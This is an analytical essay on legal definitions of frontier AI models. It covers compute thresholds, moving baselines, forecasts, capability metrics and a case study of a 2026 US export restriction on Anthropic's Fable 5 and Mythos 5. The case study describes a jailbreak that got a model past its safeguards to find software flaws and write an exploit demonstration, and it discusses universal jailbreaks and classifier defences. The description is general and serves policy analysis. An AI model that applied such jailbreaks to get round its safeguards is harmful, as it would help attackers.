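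New York's legislature originally passed a more ambitious definition. Like SB 1047, it had a cost floor of $100 million, but it also covered a model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This clause compared models by descent, so applying it required identifying the teacher model but not measuring whether the student was as good. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then $5 million buys 5×10^24, so the clause could reach models at a twentieth of the main threshold. It would have been hard to apply when a developer secretly distilled another company's model, but it was simple to apply when a company distilled its own, and there it closed an obvious gap.

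Amendments in March 2026 adopted California's wording, deleting both the cost floor and the clause on distilled models. Removing the cost floor widened New York's law. Removing the clause narrowed it, because a distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, however capable its teacher model was.

Neither state updates the number automatically. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated the definition is to use, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The performance clause of SB 1047 would have done badly on all three criteria. The department can only recommend changes, whereas the final text of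 SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold itself.

The Center for Data Innovation considers an annual review too little. It cites Epoch AI's projection that over 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, and it wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that changes as AI capabilities advance. That would again raise the questions of which tests to use and who would run them, which the May version of SB 1047 left open. A federal agency with access to the models would be better placed to answer them than a developer guessing alone before training.

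## How fast a baseline moves

The faster the industry advances, the sooner a fixed threshold covers new models and a moving baseline drops old ones. That pace looks very different depending on whether it is measured by training compute, test scores or the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026.

### Forecasting the number of models

Kumar and Manning made the most detailed forecast for compute. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which had compute estimates for more than 450 models. A model qualifies as notable if, for example, it has more than 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train, or has over a million monthly users. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because new models take some months to reach the database.

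They first projected the world's total compute for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast based on chip production and efficiency gave 3.4-fold for all AI work. They weighted the forecast three times as heavily, which gives growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other uses.

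To divide the training compute among models, they relied on a regularity in the data. If $m_{\max}$ is the largest training run of a year, the share of that year's training compute that went to models of size $m$ or smaller was roughly

$$A(m) = \left(\frac{m}{m_{\max}}\right)^{k},$$

with $k$ between 0.9 and 1.1. If $k = 1$, models within a factor of ten of the largest run get 90% of the compute, and the next factor of ten gets 9%. The program drew random models in each size range until they had used up the compute, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

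| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The median for 10^25 was 23 at the end of 2024, about the same as for 10^26 two years later and for 10^27 two years after that. To keep the total near 25, a legislature would therefore have to raise its threshold tenfold every two years.

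The contrast between the fixed and moving lines is smaller than it looks in the table, because the last column counts only new models and the others are running totals. If models stay covered once they enter the class, the moving line's medians add up to about 60 models between 2025 and 2028, compared with 81 for the 10^26 threshold. The two lines differ mainly in their yearly additions, which stay around 15 for the moving line but rise from 7 to 34 for the fixed one.

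### Why the moving count stays flat

The flat trend follows largely from an assumption. Suppose $k = 1$ and the largest run takes a share $s$ of the year's training compute. The number of models between a tenth of the largest run and the largest run itself is then about

$$N \approx \frac{1}{s}\int_{0.1}^{1}\frac{du}{u} = \frac{\ln 10}{s} \approx \frac{2.3}{s}.$$

Total compute has cancelled out, so the count depends only on how concentrated the industry is. Kumar and Manning drew $s$ from a distribution centred on about 16%, which gives 15 models. Its 5th and 95th percentiles, about 7% and 37%, give 34 and 6 models, close to their published range of 6 to 35. They used the same distribution for every year from 2025 to 2028, so the count could hardly have shown a trend.

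The assumption may still be right. The largest run's share of the year's compute has ranged from 10% in 2024 to 46% in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, excluding 78% in 2018, which Kumar and Manning treat as an outlier. The actual number of new models within a factor of ten of the leader was 7 in 2020 and 19, 16 and 11 in the next three years, with no obvious trend. Over the same four years, the number of models above a fixed line of 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 to 54. But if only two or three companies could afford to train at the largest scale, the moving line would cover fewer models each year, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was a good thing.

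They also ran the forecast backwards for 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell within the 90% intervals. This test is weaker than it seems because they had fitted the method to those same years. Accurate 90% intervals would also typically miss a couple of the 24 counts.

The results for fixed thresholds also depend on other assumptions. The database misses many smaller models, and if these take a much larger share of compute than they do in the database, the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 rises from 165 to 359. If developers spend 70% to 90% of their compute on training, the range used in another of Epoch AI's models, the median rises to 221. The totals also differ from the number of models that any one law would cover, because some models are never sold in Europe or America and companies that modify a model may take on duties of their own.

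### Counts so far

Epoch AI's own list, which runs to the middle of 2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. The forecast of 45 for the end of that year looks about right. Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI labels the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4, released that July, brings the total to three, the bottom of the forecast range of 3 to 11.

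Epoch AI has also projected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027, according to the Center for Data Innovation. That roughly agrees with the medians in the table, which are 24 for the end of 2026 and 47 for the end of 2027.

Counting has become harder because developers disclose less. For eight of the 33 models, Epoch AI gives reasons to think the model is above the threshold but no compute figure. Its estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it tested them on models whose compute it knew. Twelve of the 33 have estimates of 2.2×10^25 or less, so errors of that size could move several of them below the threshold. A regulator with the power to demand figures would count more accurately than a company or journalist checking the law's reach from outside.

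### How long a former leader stays covered

If the largest training run grows by a factor $g$ each year and a rule covers models within a factor of ten of it, a model that once led stays covered for

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

With growth of 4.5-fold a year, $t = 2.30/1.50$, so the model would stay covered for about 1.5 years. If growth slowed to threefold a year, it would stay covered for 2.1 years. Such a slowdown is possible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although compute can grow faster than spending when chips improve.

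However, records for training compute advance unevenly. GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, and no released model used ten times as much until xAI released Grok 3, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, 23 months after GPT-4's release. That put GPT-4 outside the tenfold band. Grok 3 used 9.2 times as much compute as Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5×10^25 FLOP, which would keep Gemini inside the band, but the estimates are too rough to be sure.

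A single release by a competitor can change a developer's legal position in the middle of a training run. Kumar and Manning suggest limiting this by having the regulator use the largest model that exists at the start of each three-month period as the baseline for every model trained in that period. Developers would at least know the threshold for the current quarter, though the largest training runs take longer than that.

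A rank would be simpler than a band. Epoch AI classes a model as "frontier" in its database if it was in the top five by training compute when it was released. A law written this way would cover a new model only if it entered the top five, however many companies were close behind. Models that later fell out of the top five would stay covered, so the number of covered models could still grow. A new model that ranked sixth would have no obligations, even if it were almost identical to the fifth.

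### What happened to GPT-4's level

Measured by capability, the baseline hardly moved for a year and then rose very fast. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, almost 40 points higher. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score grew almost twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four capability metrics and attributes it to reasoning models.

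Other developers meanwhile caught up with GPT-4, using less compute and eventually publishing the weights.

| Model | Months after GPT-4 | Weights | Training compute, GPT-4 = 1 | Evidence of matching GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 12 | Closed | 0.8, inferred from scores | Index 126.5, against 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | Closed | 1.8 | Index 127 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | Open | 1.8 | 89% on HumanEval, against 67% |
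| DeepSeek-R1 | 22 | Open | 0.2 | Index 139.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 29 | Open | 0.2 | Near-frontier, according to MIRI |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the score for GPT-4o. OpenAI also charged less for GPT-4o, which launched at $5 per million input tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's original price. Llama 3.1 was the first open-weight model that plausibly matched GPT-4, but Meta used almost twice as much compute to train it as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. After R1 was released in January 2025, it was hard to dispute that a much cheaper training run could produce a model as good as GPT-4. Gpt-oss-120B has about 117 billion parameters, compared with the trillion that Semafor's sources gave for GPT-4, and runs on a single data-centre chip.

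R1 did better than would be expected from algorithmic progress alone. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, matching GPT-4 after 22 months should have taken about 15% of its compute. R1 used about 19% and scored 13 points higher than GPT-4. Part of the extra improvement comes from R1's long reasoning before it answers.

A rule written in 2023 for systems "more powerful than GPT-4" would at first have covered models from one or two companies. By 2026 it would have covered models from much of the industry, including some that anyone can download.

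### How far behind open weights are

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by several months. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest version of OpenAI's December 2025 flagship, and 5.2 points lower than Claude Fable 5, released in June. At the recent pace of about one point a month, K3 was about five months behind. Two months later, it was almost nine points behind GPT-6 Astra. The lag grows until the next strong open release narrows it, so any single figure depends on when it is measured.

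Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The percentages appear to come from the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between two anonymous answers. Arena uses the rating scale used for chess players, on which only differences are meaningful, so a percentage is not very informative by itself. The top model was rated 1,503, so a 3.3% gap is about 48 points, and the closed model would win roughly 57% of votes against the open-weight one. Ordinary users would barely notice that in a single conversation, although the gap could be wider on difficult work.

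Tuning models for public benchmarks may make the lag look shorter than it is. But even a nine-month lag would be shorter than the 12 months that the Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues allow before a model no longer counts as frontier.

### A baseline that nobody outside OpenAI can run

OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the date for ending API access to three versions of GPT-4, including the June 2023 version and GPT-4 Turbo. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model with "shutdown" status no longer accepts requests through the standard API. The weights presumably still exist, but an outside tester who wants to compare a new system with GPT-4 now has to rely on old results or ask OpenAI for help.

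Old results are enough to show, for example, that Claude Fable 5 is more powerful than GPT-4. They are less useful for judging a small or specialised model close to GPT-4's level, or for a benchmark that did not exist before October. If GPT-4 was never tested on laboratory planning, for instance, a court can't find out how it would have done. Statistical linking can estimate a missing score, but only by assuming that GPT-4's strengths follow the general pattern among models.

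A drafter who wants a named baseline to last could require its developer to deposit a working copy with the regulator, along with the tools and settings for running it. The drafter could also name an open-weight model, which anyone can keep and retest even if its developer goes out of business.

### The jump in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued for a different way of comparing developers' models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the $i$-th token of a test text, given the tokens before it, then

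$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

and a lower loss is better. OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

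In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on the loss of models since GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI had tested on text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If a rule covered every model within 0.05 of the leader's loss, a former leader would stay covered for more than two years at the old rate but only about four months at the new one.

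Nobody knows how long the new rate will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump was partly a one-off. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI's test text was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which can shift the loss without any change in ability.

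Capability indexes do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed this on 5 December to differences in how well models use additional output. For example, a model with better pretraining might gain less from longer reasoning, so its test scores would rise more slowly than its loss falls.

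Comparing later models with GPT-4 by loss also produces strange results. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart and differ by 27 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica gives a similar example, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed this omission among its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Judging by loss alone, OpenAI could have claimed in 2025, with some justification, that it had trained almost nothing more powerful than GPT-4.

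### Should an overtaken model stay covered?

Michelle Lopes Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, argues for a moving threshold. Lawmakers chose 10^26 FLOP to cover a handful of systems, but it is on course to cover a couple of hundred. She argues that this imposes a "compliance tax" of audits and reports on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and makes rules meant for exceptional cases less targeted. She also objects that fixed compute thresholds miss efficient and distilled models.

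Her first argument is strongest where there are few regulators. If all 165 models in the median forecast for 2028 were subject to the EU AI Act, each member of the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit would have four or five models to watch. Fifteen new models a year would be manageable. Kumar and Manning point out that a government can also hire more people and reduce the duties on less risky models, without exempting any model entirely.

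Restricting few models is a different aim from restricting dangerous ones, though, and the two coincide only if few models are dangerous. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better one appears, but the older model will eventually stop being restricted if the baseline moves with the leading model. This happens sooner when progress is fast, which is also when regulators have had the least time to study anything.

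Supporters of a moving line have two replies. The first, based on marginal risk, is that restricting an older model protects hardly anybody once a stronger one is freely available. This depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the leader. At present they reach a given level within about five to nine months, so a line 12 months behind the leader lifts restrictions on closed models only after free substitutes exist. If the lag grew to 18 months, the same line would lift them six months before anyone could download an equivalent. A drafter who relies on marginal risk should therefore tie the baseline to the best open-weight model, as the Biden administration did in its export rule, rather than to the overall leader. Marginal risk also doesn't justify releasing the first open model to reach a dangerous level, since that release creates the substitute.

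The other reply is that defences improve, so an old model faces harder targets over time. This is plausible for hacking, because companies keep patching their software. It is much less plausible for fraud, because a scam message that was convincing in 2024 will convince many of the same people in 2027. For biological weapons, it depends on vaccines, surveillance and the screening of DNA orders, none of which improves merely because someone has trained a better model.

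GPT-4's history favours a moving line. Models at its level have been free to download since 2024 without any known catastrophe, so most of the effort of enforcing a law that still covered them all would go to systems that turned out to be tolerable. But this is evidence only about GPT-4's level. If models at another level proved dangerous, a fixed line drawn there would look far better in hindsight, because a moving line would have stopped covering them just as quickly.

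Testers could gather better evidence by keeping an old model and having it attack up-to-date software every year. A steady fall in its success rate would support the argument from defences. Experiments could also compare novices who have a restricted older model with novices who have only the best free one. If the first group did no better at dangerous tasks, restricting the older model would achieve little. If records of actual misuse showed that serious incidents nearly always involved the newest models, regulators could safely stop restricting older ones. A steady stream of incidents with models two years behind the leader would favour a fixed line, as would signs that old models become more dangerous as people build better tools around them.

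Such experiments need old models that still run. Outsiders can no longer start a yearly series with GPT-4, but they could start one with DeepSeek-R1, because anyone with enough hardware can keep running the same version indefinitely.

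## The 2026 restriction on two named models

A government that restricts models by name does not have to decide how fast a baseline should move. The US government did this in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for eighteen days. It had no general definition ready. Ten days earlier, President Trump had given officials until August to set a threshold for AI models that are good at hacking.

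### A secret threshold for hacking ability

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. It requires several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

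The order uses the word "frontier" but does not compare models with the leading ones. A two-year-old model could stay covered if it was good enough at hacking, even if the world's best model at biology was not covered. The threshold is therefore closer to fixed than to frontier-relative. Officials must "maintain" the benchmark, so they can presumably move the threshold, but outsiders would not know whether they had.

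Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training on its questions, but it also prevents them from checking their own models. The order therefore lets developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.

Participation is voluntary. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. In another section, Trump tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. Covered status therefore marks a model as both a possible danger and something defenders should have.

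The order also provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a compulsory licensing requirement, but this leaves intact any powers officials already had under other laws. The Commerce Department had such powers over exports and used them ten days later.

### Anthropic's term "Mythos-class"

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a limited group of companies that defend important software. It called this programme Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a successor in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic described on its launch page as the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to distil the model. An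 older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. More than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch, and Anthropic said Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions.

Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". It warned that Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". It also said it would keep business customers' data for 30 days when they used these models or future ones "with similar or higher capability levels".

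That policy defines the models it covers by comparison with Mythos, with a margin of about zero. It doesn't state a metric for the comparison, but this hardly matters in a company's own data policy, because Anthropic builds, tests and judges all the models concerned. The lack of a metric mattered more once officials began to apply the same standard to other companies' models.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

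On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no further details.

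The two sides disagree about how seriously Anthropic took the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan 2026, *A warning from Amazon*). Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable, and a source close to the company said nobody had objected.

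At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model to any destination or transfer it to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The public had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### Did the letter cover products, weights or a class?

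Lutnick named products. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the licence requirement as applying to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The sentence that tells Anthropic what to do shortens this to "the Mythos or Fable models", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Neither phrase contains a metric or a comparison. In the notation used earlier, the rule covers $x$ if

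$$x \in \{\text{Fable 5},\ \text{Mythos 5}\}.$$

Lutnick's letter restricted only the models it named, whereas a rule covering models "more powerful than GPT-4" restricts other models, using GPT-4 as the baseline.

The shorter phrase leaves a little room to argue that later Mythos and Fable models were covered too, but it more likely refers back to the two full names. Anthropic seems to have read it that way, since it told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that access to all its other models would continue. Those would include Mythos Preview, the first model the company had called Mythos-class. Three days earlier, Anthropic had told Glasswing partners that in most cases they would find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview. If so, the letter did not cover a nearly equal model from the same developer.

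Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS, his department's export-control bureau, can tell a specific company that it now needs a licence. BIS can do this confidentially and without a public rulemaking. The restriction could not have covered a rival's model, so to restrict an equally capable OpenAI model, Lutnick would have had to write to OpenAI.

It is harder to say whether the letter validly covered anything beyond the weights. Export law applies most naturally to weights, because someone can copy them and send them abroad. But Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a customer who uses Fable over the internet never receives the weights. A control on weights alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

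The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from Fable as a release of the model's technology. BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it stated in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. Commerce could reply that customers can distil a model by asking it enough questions. The essay counters that the rules on transfers to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of software that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it. Commerce also could not easily have put the models on its list of controlled items, because the category for model weights had disappeared along with the 2025 export rule.

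Lutnick's stated legal reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. But the restriction applied to all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, and he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

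### "Mythos level or above"

Officials described a broader rule to journalists than the one in the letter. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration before release. This definition sets the threshold at the named model's own level and includes models that match it. The official was apparently referring to hacking ability but did not name a test.

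Commentators wrote as if the order covered a class of models. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, called it a de facto ban on "Mythos-class models", and iTnews used the same term in its headline *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The shorthand was understandable, since Anthropic had described both models that way, but it wrongly suggested that the letter also required a licence for a rival model with the same abilities.

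It was also doubtful that Mythos was ahead of every other model at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute had tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no model before Mythos had completed. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), Mythos completed it in 3 out of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 out of 10. These results come from the spring, so they concern Mythos Preview. Ten runs are also too few to rank the two models, because even if both had a 25% chance of success in each run, Mythos would finish ahead in about 40% of such comparisons. GPT-5.5 was on sale throughout June, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability.

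### The argument over equal ability

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do. They had essentially asked it to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable found a few vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests of this claim. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

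These tests are good evidence that Amazon's report did not reveal any unusual ability, but they are not evidence that Fable had none. Anthropic checked whether other models could find flaws that Fable had already found, and did not test whether Fable could find flaws that the others would miss. A fairer test would be to give each model the same large programs without hints and count the flaws it found. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result, although outside experts had reached a similar view of Amazon's report before Anthropic published its tests.

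More than 80 security executives and researchers had signed *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos, Aboukhadijeh and colleagues, 2026) by 16 June. They argued that any model must be able to recognize insecure code to write secure code, and that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the findings. They went further than Anthropic by saying that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks.

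That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement on its launch page that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Alex Stamos, who led the letter, also distinguished between the two named models in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said Fable could write a proof of concept for a flaw, but only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He added that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and tell it to find all the security bugs, and that Amazon had not claimed to have done so.

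The administration did not accept the argument about other models. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026), and Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. They did not publish a test to support these claims.

The two sides were probably comparing different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce. The officials seem to have worried about what Fable could do if its safeguards failed completely, in which case an attacker would have something like Mythos 5. Other models could match everything in Amazon's report and still be much less capable than Mythos 5.

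The important question was how likely the safeguards were to fail completely. Anthropic had no record of a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, after a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours and further testing by outside groups. But its launch page disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and the company expected someone to find one eventually. These facts gave the government some reason for caution, but they had been public since the launch, so they did not explain why it acted on the day it did.

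On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the missing comparison (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted to know whether the dangerous capability was unique to one model, whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, also had it, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked what criteria it would use to lift the restriction.

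### Partial relief and the release of GPT-5.6

Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He now referred to "the Covered Models", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The phrase resembles the executive order's "covered frontier model", but it apparently referred to the same two products and involved no classified threshold.

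The restriction on Fable 5 did not change, so the government had released the version with fewer safeguards and kept the safer one off the market. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who used the model, since they had approved the organisations on the list and could not approve every member of the public. But read literally, the letter let a foreign engineer at Anthropic use Mythos 5 without a licence while still requiring one for Fable 5, which had the same weights and more safeguards.

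On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was almost level with Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI said the government had asked for a limited preview and knew who the partners were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer.

So the government did restrict a near-equal model, but by request. Timing may largely explain the difference. Delaying a release was a modest burden for OpenAI, while hundreds of millions of people already had Anthropic's model, by Anthropic's count. OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the matter had told Axios after the first letter.

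The preview also held back models that were not close to Mythos level. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and OpenAI described the middle one, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. A limit based on ability would presumably not have covered Terra. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but did not want it to become the long-term default.

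### Withdrawal and its conditions

On 30 June, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited but did not publish a BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users. Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

The main known change was a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That seems to support the company's view that the original release was reasonable, though the researchers' judgement is known only from Anthropic's account.

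The letter of 12 June did not cover future models, but under the terms of its withdrawal Anthropic agreed to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and "future models", according to DW. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised the government early access to any model that would "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. This promise defines the models it covers by comparison with the frontier, and "materially" implies that they must exceed it by some margin, but Anthropic did not say how it would measure the frontier or the margin.

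Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models. Anthropic had urged the government to use the same baseline, without success. Under the proposal, a jailbreak also scores higher if it works for many kinds of attack, takes little skill to use or is easy to find.

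### When the names stopped matching the abilities

In June, the name Mythos was a fairly good guide to ability, but it became a poorer one within weeks. In July, Claude Opus 5 nearly equalled Fable 5 in general ability. By September, Claude Opus 5.5, from a product line that had ranked below Mythos, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many tests.

The table applies four possible definitions to Anthropic's models.

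| Definition | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two names in the letter | Covered | Covered | Probably not | No |
| The weights of Mythos 5 | Covered | Covered | No | No |
| At least Mythos 5's hacking ability, safeguards off | Covered | Covered | Borderline | Depends on the test |
| At least Mythos 5's hacking ability, safeguards on | Covered | No | Borderline | Depends on the test and the safeguards |

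Fable 5 shows why a drafter has to specify whether the metric applies to the weights or to the product. With its classifiers on, Fable made no progress on the offensive hacking tasks in Anthropic's own tests, but it was as good as Mythos 5 on most other work. A rule about the product would exempt Fable until someone found a universal jailbreak, and by then it would be too late to restrict anyone who had already used the jailbreak. A rule about the weights would cover Fable however good its safeguards were, which would give Anthropic less reason to improve them.

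Commerce avoided this choice in June by naming the models, but someone would have had to make it for the next model. If Commerce had kept the restriction and extended it to each new Mythos and Fable, the restriction would not have covered Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1 on some tests, so if Commerce had instead restricted every "Mythos-class" model, it would have had to decide which of those tests were relevant to hacking.

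### Speed against coverage

Restricting two named products was fast, with about nine hours between the government's call at 1 p.m. and the loss of public access. A rule covering every model with the same hacking ability would have required testing many models, and Anthropic took up to two and a half weeks to publish its comparison of nine models. If an attacker really had been about to use Fable against a power grid, the government could not have waited that long.

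Naming the models also made clear which ones the restriction covered, so Anthropic did not have to estimate training compute or guess which benchmark a court would prefer. A developer could try to evade such a rule by renaming the same weights, but this is a minor problem when the regulator is watching one company and can send another letter within hours. It would be much more serious for a law that listed dozens of products and took a year to amend.

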